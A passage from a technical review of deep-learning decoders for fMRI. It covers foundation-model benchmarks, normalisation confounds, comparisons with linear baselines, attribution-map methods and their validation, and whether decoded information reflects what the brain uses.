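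Another experiment does show a benefit from depth. Lane and colleagues attached the classifier at different levels of CortexMAE and measured its accuracy on the objects. Accuracy was 15.2% on the input to the first transformer layer, 25.9% after four layers and 30.6% after all twelve. The deeper layers must therefore compute something that this classifier cannot easily extract from the input by itself, so for the objects, at least, the network adds more than a convenient format.

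The object scores come from about 5,000 clips, all from a single test person. Lane and colleagues repeated the pretraining eight times and found a standard deviation of 0.7 points, but this spread doesn't measure differences between people. The scores show that the decoder can work on a new person with new pictures. It is unknown how well it would work on average, and the smaller differences between models might reverse in another person.

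### Static anatomy and changing activity

A scan contains a nearly constant picture of the head as well as small changes over time. To test which of these CortexMAE learns from, Lane and colleagues changed how they normalised its input. Their standard procedure first rescales the time series at each location to mean zero and standard deviation one, then rescales each volume across space, which reduces fluctuations shared by the whole brain. The next table shows the accuracy with and without these steps. The results for sex and age group come from a different dataset, of people aged 36 to over 100.

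| Normalisation | HCP conditions | Objects | Sex | Age group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over time and across space | 98.8% | 31.4% | 87.6% | 48.1% |
| Over time only | 97.7% | 26.3% | 87.3% | 50.8% |
| Neither | 16.1% | 5.5% | 79.1% | 40.2% |
| Over time, but only after pretraining | 74.9% | 9.5% | 74.5% | 40.8% |
| Score without information from the scan | 17% | 7% | 50% | 25% |

Without normalisation at each location, task accuracy fell to the level of always naming the most common condition, while sex prediction stayed far above chance. This happened because constant differences in brightness between locations are much larger than the changes that accompany neural activity. Suppose two locations have brightnesses of 1,000 and 600, and each changes by about 10 with neural activity. If a network trained to fill in hidden patches is penalised by the square of its error, confusing the two brightnesses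 adds 160,000 to the penalty, while missing a change in activity adds only 100. The network therefore learns the constant brightness of each location and almost ignores the changes.

A person's anatomy is the same in all 21 HCP conditions, so a model cannot use it to identify the task. A model can, however, predict sex from anatomy without using brain activity, because men's and women's brains differ in size and shape. CortexMAE's 98.9% accuracy on the HCP conditions must come from something that changes during the scan, which could include head movement, breathing or drift as well as brain activity.

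What the network had learned, rather than the data, limited its accuracy to 16.1%. When Lane and colleagues normalised the input of the same kind of network after pretraining, accuracy rose to 74.9%. The same step helped three other foundation models, SwiFT, Brain-JEPA and NeuroSTORM, whose developers had apparently omitted it. Their accuracy rose from 16.9–20.7% with their official preprocessing to 63.6–73.6% with normalisation, still below the connectivity baseline. Normalisation also lowered NeuroSTORM's accuracy at predicting sex from 82.7% to 73.5%, and Alzheimer's disease from 66.8% to 53.5%, which suggests that these predictions had relied partly on static features.

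*Brain-Semantoks* (Gijsen, Schulz and Ritter, 2025) describes a related weakness in two earlier models, BrainLM and Brain-JEPA. Both were trained on data that kept a constant offset for each brain region, which comes from the scanner. A linear classifier on top of either model performed at chance on a dataset whose preprocessing had removed these offsets.

### Predicting states and predicting traits

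Deep networks have a much clearer advantage in decoding cognitive states, which change within the same person, than in decoding traits, which are properties of a person such as age, sex or a diagnosis. For traits, BRAINMARKS gives each model one resting scan of five to seven minutes per person and trains a linear classifier on the model's output. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, so guessing between two classes gives 50%.

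Connectivity scored 57% to 60% on autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, Alzheimer's disease and Parkinson's disease, and CortexMAE with flattened maps scored 59% to 62%. The ranking of models changed from one disorder to the next, and none was reliably better than connectivity on all four. Differences were clearer for sex, where CortexMAE reached 87.4% and connectivity 81.9%, and for age, where CortexMAE's three-dimensional version reached 53.4% and connectivity 45.6%. Lane and colleagues suspect that the age result reflects the thinning of the cortex in older people, which volumes can reveal, in which case the advantage would again come from anatomy.

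One reason for the contrast is the number of labelled examples. The HCP conditions supply about 19,000 training clips, while each trait dataset has 301 to 578 people for training, with one label per person. Another possible reason is that CortexMAE processed unlabelled scans of the HCP tasks during pretraining. That helped only a little, since a version pretrained on resting scans alone still identified 97.5% of the conditions.

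Marraffini, Mahuas and colleagues (2026), in *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot*, found a larger failure when they tried to predict cognitive ability from resting scans of 955 HCP participants. Their target was a summary of 58 behavioural measures. They applied the same regression method to each model's output and to the connectivity matrix of the same input, and measured the correlation between predicted and actual scores:

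| Model | Correlation using the model's output | Correlation using connectivity |
|---|---|---|
| BrainLM, 111 million weights | 0.050 | 0.393 |
| BrainLM, 650 million weights | 0.003 | 0.393 |
| Brain-JEPA | 0.004 | 0.352 |
| BrainMass | 0.452 | 0.504 |

BrainMass did much better than the others, probably because it takes the connectivity matrix as its input, but it still did worse than using that matrix directly.

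Marraffini and colleagues blame the training objective. BrainLM learns to reconstruct hidden parts of the signal by minimising the squared error

$$L=\frac{1}{VT}\sum_{v,t}\big(z_v(t)-\hat z_v(t)\big)^2,$$

where $z_v(t)$ is the normalised signal of region $v$ and $\hat z_v(t)$ the reconstruction. A pattern that makes up 1% of the signal's variance can lower this loss by at most 1%, however much it reveals about the person. Heartbeat, breathing, head motion and drift account for much more of the variance. The network therefore spends its capacity on them, and a larger network does so more thoroughly. Brain-JEPA predicts an internal summary of the hidden parts instead of the signal itself, but it derives that summary from the same noisy input.

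They also propose where the useful information lies. Connectivity describes pairs of regions, but groups of three can have structure that no pair reveals. The co-skewness of regions $i$, $j$ and $k$,

$$S_{ijk}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_t z_i(t)\,z_j(t)\,z_k(t),$$

is positive if, for example, the three regions occasionally peak together. BrainLM's reconstructions partly preserved the correlations between pairs, with a relative error of 29–47%. They largely destroyed the co-skewness, with an error 2.6 to 6.2 times the energy of the original.

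This evidence supports the criticism of the training objective better than the claim about triples. Ordinary connectivity contains no information about triples, yet it predicts cognitive ability with a correlation of 0.39. BrainLM must therefore have lost or obscured useful information about pairs as well. When Marraffini and colleagues retrained the smaller BrainLM to preserve plain connectivity, the correlation obtained from its reconstructed signals rose from 0.034 to 0.325. A loss that also used the co-skewness raised it to 0.379, or to 0.392 with HCP training data. These gains only restore the accuracy that connectivity from the original scans already gave. The network's internal summary, which is supposed to be the useful product of pretraining, remained nearly useless for predicting cognitive ability.

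Triples of regions may still help a little. Marraffini and colleagues used co-skewness to choose combinations of regions and then computed connectivity between those combinations. This linear method, which uses no pretrained network, raised the correlation from 0.393 to 0.431 with one division of the brain into regions and from 0.542 to 0.571 with another.

CortexMAE also learned by filling in hidden patches and decodes states accurately, so reconstruction training does not prevent accurate state decoding. A likely explanation is that tasks change activity over large parts of the cortex, so the response accounts for more of the variance than the subtle differences related to cognitive ability. Marraffini and colleagues caution that activity evoked by tasks may behave differently from the traits they studied.

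Gijsen and colleagues used a different objective, training Brain-Semantoks to produce the same summary from two long segments of one person's resting scan. This should favour stable properties of the person over momentary noise. With a linear classifier on top, Brain-Semantoks averaged 52.7% balanced accuracy over twelve traits, against 50.7% for connectivity and about 47% for fine-tuned versions of BrainLM and Brain-JEPA. But connectivity was as good or better on several traits, including autism, schizophrenia and age in children. In BRAINMARKS, Brain-Semantoks scored below connectivity on four of the six traits, including autism and sex, so the small average gain depends on the choice of datasets.

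### When a linear mapping is enough

The doubts about nonlinear models predate the current foundation models. In *Different scaling of linear models and deep learning in UKBiobank brain images*, Schulz, Yeo and colleagues (2020) trained linear models, kernel methods (an older family of nonlinear models) and deep networks on brain images from up to 8,000 people. All three predicted age, sex, intelligence, income and household size with about equal accuracy. But on photographs of clothing, convolutional networks beat the best kernel method by 3.4 points with 8,000 training images, and most kernel methods beat the linear models.

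Schulz and colleagues suggest that noise hides nonlinear structure in brain scans. When they added noise to images of handwritten digits, the advantage of kernel methods over linear models gradually disappeared. In a simulation with two overlapping classes, the ideal boundary between them changed from a U shape to a straight line as the noise increased. Their study concerned traits, not cognitive states, and linear models were still improving at the largest sample size, so it did not rule out usable nonlinear structure in brain scans.

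Ciferri, Ferrante and Toschi (2026), in *Retrieval-Based Brain Decoding by Alignment, not Complexity*, reached a similar conclusion for the content of perception. Their decoders map a person's brain activity to the numbers with which a pretrained network describes a picture, a sentence or a piece of music. They then pick the candidate with the most similar description. The comparison included ridge regression, which minimises squared error, and two decoders trained with a contrastive loss:

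$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\frac{e^{S_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{S_{ij}/\tau}}.$$

Here $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between the prediction from scan $i$ and the description of stimulus $j$, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss penalises close competitors. The loss is low when each prediction is closer to the description of its own stimulus than to the others, even if the predicted values are far from the true ones. One contrastive decoder was linear, and the other had nonlinear steps between its layers.

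| Stimulus | Chance | Ridge regression | Linear, contrastive | Nonlinear, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 20.9% |
| Stories | 0.4% | 29.1% | 42.0% | 38.2% |
| Music | 1.7% | 22.7% | 33.1% | 25.4% |

The linear contrastive decoder was the best at picking the right stimulus on all three datasets. Ridge regression was the worst, even though it had the smallest squared error on all three. Comparing only the nonlinear decoder with ridge regression would have shown a clear gain, which researchers might have credited to the architecture even though it came from the loss function.

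Ciferri and colleagues limit their claim to data prepared in the common way, with one averaged or fitted response per stimulus. That preparation removes the time course, so they could not test recurrent networks or transformers that use it. Their nonlinear decoders were shallow, and they tested each decoder on people who had also supplied training data. They also point out that the pretrained network already computes a complex description of the stimulus. The result therefore shows that a linear map is enough to connect the measured response to those descriptions, not that the brain processes pictures linearly.

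Deep decoders sometimes outperform linear ones. In *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity*, Banville, Benchetrit and colleagues (2025) found that deep decoders improved on linear baselines by a factor of 1.1 to 1.2 for ordinary fMRI scanners and 1.2 for scanners with a stronger magnet. For EEG, which is noisier, the factor was 1.9 to 2.4. This larger gain suggests that noise does not always make a linear decoder the best choice. However, EEG also tracks responses over milliseconds, which may give deep networks timing information that fMRI blurs.

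### Larger datasets and larger models

Deep networks might pull further ahead with more data, as they did in language processing. Lane and colleagues pretrained CortexMAE on subsets of between 50 and 880 people and found that its reconstruction loss $L$ on new HCP participants followed a power law in the amount of data $D$:

$$L(D)\propto D^{-0.01}.$$

Ten times as much data thus lowers the loss by about 2%. With the exponent of −0.1 that they cite for language models, the reduction would be about 21%. On the Natural Scenes Dataset, which was not used in pretraining, improvement slowed to below the 2% rate. Enlarging the network stopped helping at about 37 million weights. Accuracy on the 24 kinds of object still rose by about 5 percentage points from the smallest dataset to the largest, so a small change in loss can accompany a useful gain in decoding.

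Pretraining on more scans does not always help. CortexMAE did worse after pretraining on the UK Biobank, a large British health study, than on the HCP, even though the UK Biobank provided ten times as much data. Lane and colleagues call this analysis preliminary because they had tested the UK Biobank pipeline much less.

In *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models*, Ye, Pan and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of data and the size of the network together. They drew between 2,585 and 63,401 recordings from more than 200 datasets and trained networks with about 2 million to 92 million weights, all with the same objective. They then tested the networks on twelve traits. For the same amount of computation, more data was better than a larger network on eight traits, and neither was clearly better on the other four. Larger networks benefited more from additional data.

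The network that Ye and colleagues selected, which has 10.4 million weights, had the highest average score on six traits from datasets absent from its pretraining. It beat BrainLM, which has 111 million weights and used about a hundred times as much computation. The test compared it only with other foundation models, so it does not show whether any of them outperforms connectivity. Ye and colleagues did not test decoding of cognitive states. Their largest dataset is only about 25 times the size of their smallest, so they warn against extrapolating far beyond it.

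## What attribution maps reveal about the network

Researchers compute attribution maps to find which voxels a decoder uses, since neither high accuracy nor a lead over simpler models identifies them. These maps score each voxel for its part in the network's decision. The voxels that matter to a decoder are not always those that respond to the cognitive state, even when the decoder is linear, yet researchers often treat the map as a picture of how the brain performs the task.

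### Weights and activation patterns

A linear decoder seems easy to explain, because its weights specify exactly how it combines the voxels. Many researchers plotted these weights on the brain and assumed that large ones marked regions related to the task. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, called this a widespread misconception. They used the same kind of two-voxel example as Hebart and Baker, in which one voxel only helps to cancel the noise in the other. Here voxel 1 contains the signal $s$ plus a disturbance $d$ such as the heartbeat, and voxel 2 contains only the disturbance:

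$$x_1 = s + d,\qquad x_2 = d.$$

The best weights are (1, −1), equal in magnitude even though only voxel 1 contains the signal. A surgeon who used such weights to locate a brain function could operate in the wrong place.

A voxel without signal can have a larger weight than a voxel with signal. In another of their examples, voxel 1 alone distinguishes two equally common conditions with 93% accuracy, while voxel 2 alone does no better than chance. Because the noise in the two voxels is correlated, the best linear decoder gives voxel 2 twice the weight of voxel 1 and reaches 99% accuracy.

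Haufe and colleagues propose converting the weights $w$ into an activation pattern $a$, which shows how strongly the decoded signal appears in each voxel:

$$a=\frac{\Sigma_x w}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat s)},\qquad \hat s = w^\top x.$$

Here $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the voxels and $\hat s$ is the decoder's output. In the two-voxel example, if $s$ and $d$ are uncorrelated and have variances $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_d^2$,

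$$a=\frac{1}{\sigma_s^2}\begin{pmatrix}\sigma_s^2+\sigma_d^2&\sigma_d^2\\ \sigma_d^2&\sigma_d^2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The activation pattern correctly shows that only voxel 1 contains the signal. The weights still describe the decoder accurately, since it would do worse without voxel 2. The activation pattern describes how whatever the decoder extracts appears in the data, so if a decoder identifies a task from head movement, its pattern shows where head movement affects the scan.

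For a decoder fitted by ordinary least squares, the pattern is proportional to each voxel's covariance with the label, so the conversion amounts to analyzing one voxel at a time. Researchers still use it for other linear decoders. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applied it to support vector machines trained on the connections between brain regions.

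### Gradients, baselines and relevance

In a deep network, the effect of one voxel depends on the others, so no single weight describes it. Most attribution methods therefore explain one decision at a time. Let $f(x)$ be the network's score for a task, given the scan $x$. Gradient analysis assigns voxel $v$ the value

$$r_v=\left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_v}\right|,$$

which measures how strongly the score would respond to a slight change in that voxel's signal.

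Integrated gradients compares the scan with a neutral baseline $b$, such as an array of zeros or the average scan. It divides the difference between their scores among the voxels:

$$r_v=(x_v-b_v)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_v}\,d\alpha.$$

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline $b$ to the scan $x$, and its attributions for all voxels add up to $f(x)-f(b)$.

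Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the score itself. It starts at the output and works back through the layers, and each unit passes its share to the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\,R_j.$$

In this formula, $a_i$ is the output of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $j$ in the next layer, and $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$. In the basic version, total relevance is the same in every layer, so the relevance of all voxels adds up to the score.

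Attribution methods can give different but correct results for the same scan because they measure different things. Suppose the score is $2x_1+5x_2$, and in one scan voxel 1 is 3 units above its usual level of zero while voxel 2 is at its usual level, also zero. Gradient analysis gives the voxels 2 and 5, because a change in voxel 2 would have more effect. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives them 6 and 0, as does LRP, because voxel 1 produced the whole score in this scan.

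Integrated gradients also works when the score levels off. If the score equals a voxel's signal up to 1 and then stops rising, the gradient at a signal of 2 is zero, even though the voxel produced the entire score. Integrated gradients assigns the voxel the full score of 1.

None of these methods solves the problem that Haufe and colleagues identified. In the two-voxel example with $s=1$ and $d=3$, gradient analysis gives both voxels a value of 1. Integrated gradients and LRP give 4 to voxel 1 and −3 to voxel 2, which contains no signal. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, constructed a nonlinear case with two signals and one disturbance:

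$$x_1=s_1+d,\qquad x_2=s_2-d,\qquad x_3=d.$$

The label depends on whether $s_1s_2$ is positive or negative. The best classifier computes $(x_1-x_3)(x_2+x_3)$, where $x_3$ contains only the disturbance. The gradient for $x_3$ is $s_1-s_2$, so if $s_1=1$ and $s_2=-1$, the gradients for the three inputs have sizes 1, 1 and 2, and $x_3$ appears the most important. PatternLocal, which extends the activation pattern to nonlinear models, correctly assigns $x_3$ zero importance. Its developers tested it on artificial images and on brain scans with artificial lesions. The method needs enough training examples similar to the one it explains.

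*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) concludes that methods with this weakness cannot be used to answer questions about confounding. If a map highlights a ventricle, for example, the network may be using the signal there as a shortcut, or it may be using it to subtract noise from the cortical signal.

### Nine methods on three fMRI datasets

In their 2023 benchmark, Thomas and colleagues compared nine attribution methods on the ten networks they had trained for each of three datasets (heat or rejection, HCP movements and HCP working memory pictures). They used each method to explain the network's score for the correct label on every scan from the test participants, then combined the maps across networks and participants into one map per cognitive state.

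They first compared these maps with known activation from two sources. One was a conventional analysis of the same scans with the general linear model (GLM). The other was NeuroQuery, a meta-analysis program that predicts the activation for a phrase such as "face perception" from 13,459 publications. They measured similarity by mutual information, which is high if the value of a voxel in one map helps to predict its value in the other. Unlike a correlation, it also allows for networks that recognise a state by unusually low activity in some regions.

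To measure faithfulness, or how well a map picks out the input that the network relies on, they set the highest-scoring voxels to zero. They increased the share of voxels set to zero from 0% to 50% of the brain and recorded the share at which accuracy first fell to chance. The smaller that share, the more faithful the map.

Thomas and colleagues also ran two sanity checks, comparing each method's maps for the trained networks with its maps for a network with random weights and for a network that had memorised shuffled labels. If a method produces much the same map in all cases, the map reveals little about what the network has learned.

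| Method | How it scores a voxel | Agrees with known activation | Faithful | Passes sanity checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient analysis | Size of the gradient | Yes | No | Yes |
| SmoothGrad | Average size of the gradient over 50 noisy copies of the scan | Yes | No | No |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values removed on the way back | Yes | No | Yes |
| Guided GradCAM | Guided backpropagation times a coarse map from the last convolutional layer | Yes | No | Yes |
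| Input × gradient | Signal times gradient | No | Yes | No |
| Integrated gradients | Share of the change in score from a baseline | No | Yes | No |
| DeepLift | The same, traced back layer by layer | No | Yes | No |
| DeepLift SHAP | DeepLift averaged over 50 random scans as baselines | No | Yes | Yes |
| LRP | Share of the score, traced back layer by layer | No | Yes | No |

These verdicts are relative, so "no" means a method did worse than others, not that it failed completely. For pictures of faces, most methods highlighted the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces. Only the methods in the top four rows also clearly highlighted other regions that the GLM found, such as the upper part of the superior temporal gyrus.

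### Why faithful maps agree less with known activation

Every method that did well on agreement did poorly on faithfulness, and vice versa. Thomas and colleagues attribute this to redundancy among neighbouring voxels. If 100 voxels respond to faces in almost the same way and the network uses ten of them, the GLM marks all 100, but a perfectly faithful map marks only those ten.

Networks can also identify a state by low activity, as both versions of DeepLight did with tongue movements. In that study of pretraining, Thomas and colleagues found that the three-dimensional version also identified faces partly by reduced activity in the parahippocampal place area, which responds to pictures of places, and identified places partly by reduced activity in the fusiform face area. Using reduced activity is a sensible way to tell the two apart, but it means that the attribution map for "faces" highlights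 a place region. Anyone who saw only the map could wrongly conclude that this region becomes more active when people look at faces.

The occlusion test probably exaggerates the difference in faithfulness. In a linear network, setting a voxel to zero lowers the score by exactly $w_vx_v$, which is what input × gradient computes. The test therefore favours methods that compare the scan with zero. Gradient analysis and SmoothGrad also ignore the sign of the gradient, so their highest-scoring voxels include some that count against the correct label, and removing those can raise that label's score.

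Replacing voxels with zeros also creates scans unlike any in the training data. Thomas and colleagues note that the network may then consistently misclassify these scans as another state, which pushes accuracy below chance. A fall to chance accuracy therefore does not prove that all the useful information is gone. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), which examined such tests on breast scans, the results depend on design choices such as what replaces the removed input. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review of the wider field, reports that rankings of attribution methods differ between models, datasets and test procedures, and that integrated gradients and input × gradient often score low on faithfulness.

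To understand the network, Thomas and colleagues prefer DeepLift SHAP, the only faithful method that also did well in the sanity checks. To study the link between brain activity and cognitive states, they recommend guided backpropagation or, for networks it does not suit, gradient analysis. The second recommendation is less convincing because it rests on agreement with the GLM and the meta-analysis. If these are the standard for a correct map of the brain, researchers could use them directly. A network's map would be more useful where it differed from them, but the difference could be either a discovery or an error. Thomas and colleagues advise comparing every map with a conventional analysis, and think simpler decoders would often be enough for studies with few cognitive states and up to about a hundred people.

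### Brain scans with a known answer

A better test requires data in which researchers know where the useful information is. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, created such tests from about 45,000 structural scans, which show the brain's anatomy rather than its activity. They processed measurements such as the volume of the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain, so that each was specific to one structure, then trained networks to predict them. When they removed that structure from the images, the networks could hardly predict its measurement. Other tests used artificial diseases that combined several structures, and real lesions whose location differed between people.

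GradCAM, which produces a coarse map from the network's last layers, often failed to highlight the correct structure. LRP highlighted large areas unrelated to the measurement. SmoothGrad was consistently accurate. On ordinary photographs the ranking was reversed, so the developers of GradCAM and LRP could have found them reliable even though they can mislead neuroimaging researchers.

Siegel and colleagues treat all relevance outside the target structure as spurious, but a network might use voxels elsewhere to cancel noise, as in the two-voxel example. Removing the target would then still destroy the prediction, since the other voxels are useless alone. Because SmoothGrad is based on gradients, it should also highlight such voxels. Its maps stayed close to the target, so most of the extra areas in the LRP maps were probably errors.

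LRP and SmoothGrad performed very differently on the structural test than on the occlusion test of Thomas and colleagues. This may be partly because a map scores higher on the structural test for covering the correct region, whichever voxels within it the network uses. fMRI signals are also more widely distributed than the volume of one structure, so SmoothGrad's success may not carry over to decoders of cognitive states.

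The choice of attribution method can change a scientific conclusion. Siegel and colleagues trained a network to predict age from brain scans and applied it to people with multiple sclerosis. The ventricles appeared especially important to the network's predictions for these patients under LRP, but less important than in healthy people under SmoothGrad and DeepLift.

Researchers rarely check which interpretability method is right for their data. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026), in *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, reviewed about 409 studies and found that researchers often choose a method without considering its known problems. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* found that only 4 of 32 studies measured the quality of their attribution maps. Most of the others relied on visual inspection or comparison with known anatomy.

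### Similar accuracy, different maps

The quality of a map depends on the network as well as the method. *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding Using Deep Neural Networks* (McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues, 2023) first tested decoders on artificial images of three classes, with active patches at known locations. Each patch was active in one, two or all three classes. A correct map for a class should highlight each patch according to how much it distinguishes that class from the others, so patches active in all three should not be highlighted. All the decoders classified new images perfectly, but their maps varied widely in how well they correlated with the correct one.

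McClure and colleagues then trained decoders on the seven HCP tasks. Each example was one person's activation map for a task, in most cases the difference between the main condition and its control. The correct attribution map isn't known for real scans, so they approximated it by subtracting the person's average activation map over all tasks from their activation map for each task. They also tested whether a decoder's gradients indicated the changes that would turn one task's activation into another's.

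Accuracy on 95 new people ranged from 91.3%, for a classifier that compared each scan with the average scan for each task, to 99.2%, for a linear network. The convolutional networks scored 98.1% to 98.9%, which was not significantly worse than the linear network. The attribution maps differed much more than the accuracies did. The convolutional network that scored 98.1% had the best maps on both measures. With ordinary training, the same network scored 98.4%, but its maps were significantly worse.

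What set the better network apart was adversarial training. For each training scan $x$ with label $y$, the procedure looks for a small disturbance $\delta$ that makes the correct answer as unlikely as possible:

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\;p(y\mid x+\delta).$$

The network then trains on the disturbed scan. For the HCP data, the limit $\varepsilon$ corresponded to a tenth of a standard deviation per voxel.

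A linear example suggests why adversarial training improves the map. A disturbance of size $\varepsilon$ can change a linear score by at most $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert$, where $w$ is the weight vector. Suppose 100 voxels carry the same signal. A decoder responds to that signal in the same way whether it gives one voxel a weight of 1 or all 100 a weight of 0.01 each. But the length of the weight vector is 1 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, so the worst disturbance has a tenth of the effect. Adversarial training therefore favours decoders that use many redundant voxels, and their maps look more like a conventional activation map.

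This makes the new network's map more informative about the brain, but it does not explain the old network, which may have used only a few of those voxels. McClure and colleagues also judge maps against an approximate correct map based on differences in activation between tasks. That map would include any differences caused by people moving differently in the motor task or seeing brighter pictures in the emotion task.

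Multiplying the gradient by the signal gives a voxel with little signal a value near zero, however strongly the network responds to it. McClure and colleagues used this method to map how a language scan would have to change for the network to classify it as motor. The map showed activity decreasing in regions active during language but not increasing around the central sulcus, where the motor cortex lies. They also cite earlier work in which integrated gradients and guided backpropagation failed the random-weights check. Guided backpropagation did well on this check in the fMRI benchmark, so a method that passes on one network may fail on another.

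### Counterfactual explanations

An alternative to scoring voxels is to ask what would have to change in an activation map for the network to choose another label. In *Counterfactual Explanation of Brain Activity Classifiers Using Image-To-Image Transfer*, Matsui, Taki and colleagues (2022) did this for a network that classified maps of the seven HCP tasks with about 92% accuracy. They trained a second network, the generator, to turn a map for one task into a similar one that the classifier would assign to another task. The difference between the two maps is the explanation. Training penalised the generator if its maps looked artificial, if the classifier did not choose the intended task, or if converting a map back did not restore the original.

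The generator changed the classifier's answer to the intended task for 476 of 478 correctly classified maps. As a control, Matsui and colleagues added the difference between the two tasks' average maps, which changed the answer to the intended task for only four, so the classifier's decisions depend on more than the average difference. Because only the generator was trained to change the classifier's answer, its higher success rate doesn't prove that its changes are more faithful to the brain.

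Counterfactuals can also explain individual mistakes. The classifier had labelled one person's emotion scan as social, and the generator corrected this by adding activity at the back of the brain, in regions that process basic visual information. Matsui and colleagues infer that the classifier had learned to recognise the emotion task partly from visual responses to the task's pictures. The generator's changes corrected the label for all 40 misclassified maps, and the largest 20% of the changes were enough to correct 24 of them.

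When Matsui and colleagues applied the generator repeatedly to the same map, a faint texture sometimes appeared that did not resemble brain activity. They extracted 12 such textures and added them to real maps from various tasks. On average, the classifier then assigned 55% of the maps to the task associated with the added texture, compared with about 14% expected by chance. This shows that the classifier was sensitive to patterns that probably have no biological meaning, but not that it needed them to classify ordinary scans.

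### Maps that highlight the expected regions

Many papers present an attribution map as evidence that their network has learned something real about the brain. For example, *SLIM-Brain* (2025), which describes an fMRI foundation model, compares its map for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder with a meta-analysis of earlier studies and takes the overlap as a sign that the learned features match established findings. *Decoding Naturalistic Speech from fMRI with Temporal Modeling and Multimodal Alignment* (2026) is more cautious. Its three models all gave high importance to the side of the temporal lobe, which is plausible for speech. The paper calls this encouraging but notes that the maps do not establish that these regions play a causal role, and that the maps lack the expected difference between the left and right hemispheres.

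How much such a map supports the neural claim depends on how likely it would be if the decoder used a confound instead:

$$\frac{P(\text{map}\mid\text{decoder uses the cognitive state})}{P(\text{map}\mid\text{decoder uses a confound})}.$$

If an attribution map had a 90% chance of appearing when the network relies on the cognitive state and an 80% chance when it relies on a confound, the ratio would be about 1.1, and the map would be almost no evidence for either explanation. For many confounds the two probabilities are close, because the confound affects the same regions as the cognitive state. For example, a harder working memory task takes more effort, which raises activity in the frontal and parietal regions where researchers expect to find working memory.

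Choosing among attribution methods can weaken the evidence further. If nine misleading maps each had an independent 10% chance of looking plausible, there would be a 61% chance that at least one did. The true figure would be lower because attribution methods are related, but a researcher who tries several and publishes the most convincing map is still more likely to publish a plausible but misleading one than a researcher who tries only one. Because the methods are related, agreement between them is also weak confirmation. *MAC-Net* (2026), which predicts cognitive ability from task fMRI, found that three methods ranked the features almost identically, but notes that all three use gradients of the same network and the same baseline.

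Averaging attribution maps can hide a faulty rule that the network has learned. *Rhamba* (2026), which presents a network for resting scans, maps attributions only for people whom the network classified correctly. It squares the attributions, smooths them, averages them over time, people and five training runs, and displays only the highest values. These steps reduce noise, but they also favour regions that the network uses in everyone. If the network recognised some people by movement at the edge of the brain, in places that differed from person to person, averaging would weaken the attributions there. Leaving out misclassified people removes further evidence of faulty rules. Matsui and colleagues found a classifier's dependence on visual regions by examining a misclassified scan.

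An attribution map that highlights the expected regions can still be evidence against some explanations of a decoder's accuracy. If the attribution method has done well in tests on similar data and gives little weight to the ventricles, the area near the eyes and the edge of the brain, the decoder is less likely to rely on a shortcut confined to those places. Researchers can check this by training a new decoder on the highlighted regions alone. If it does about as well on new people, that accuracy can be reached without artefacts found only in other regions. The original network might still use those artefacts, and head movement or breathing could also affect the highlighted regions.

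Unexpected maps are often more informative, because they can reveal a confound that nobody had considered. *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models* reports that the cues telling people which hand movement to imagine biased deep networks but not standard classifiers. Its attribution maps cover both electrodes and time, which can help separate a response to the cue from the imagined movement that follows. This is harder in fMRI because the BOLD signal is slow.

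Researchers can also give the network a suspected confound as an extra input. *MAC-Net* did this with head motion, which received a substantial share of the attribution, so the model's predictions depended partly on the motion measurements. A low share would have been harder to interpret. The paper notes that correlated features can exchange attribution with almost no change in the predictions, so a network could get the same information from the brain data instead of the motion measurements.

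## Whether the brain uses the information a decoder finds

If a decoder's score is reliable, no confound explains it, it holds for new people and tasks, and an attribution map correctly identifies the voxels involved, then the network responds to neural activity that changes with the cognitive state. That activity may still be a by-product that affects nothing else in the brain. Similarly, a mechanic can tell how fast an engine is turning from its noise, even though the noise doesn't drive the wheels.

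Whether a signal is information depends on what receives it. de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, argue that neuroimaging researchers usually treat themselves as the receiver, when they should ask what the rest of the cortex can do with the signal. Their example is a thermostat connected to a heater by a wire. In one design, the heater runs for as long as current flows. In another, each pulse of current switches the heater from off to on or from on to off. Someone who measured only the current could not tell which design was in use. Similarly, a neuron's firing rate could differ reliably between two pictures while the next brain area responded only to the timing of the spikes. A researcher could then decode the picture from a firing rate that the brain does not use.

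In *Ghosts in machine learning for cognitive neuroscience*, Carlson, Goddard and colleagues (2018) describe three often unseen problems, or "ghosts", of decoding research. One is the difficulty of telling information that can be decoded from information the brain uses. The other two are finding out what information a classifier relies on and checking the assumptions about the brain implicit in the methods. They see no easy solution to any of the three.

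### The decoder's dictum

Three of Carlson's co-authors, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, had set out the problem in detail in *Decoding the Brain*. They reconstruct the reasoning behind the decoder's dictum as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Decoding reveals information that is latent in neural activity.
2. If a population of neurons represents something in a code, there must be some way to decode it.
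3. A representation is a state that carries information about what caused it, in a format that the rest of the system can use.
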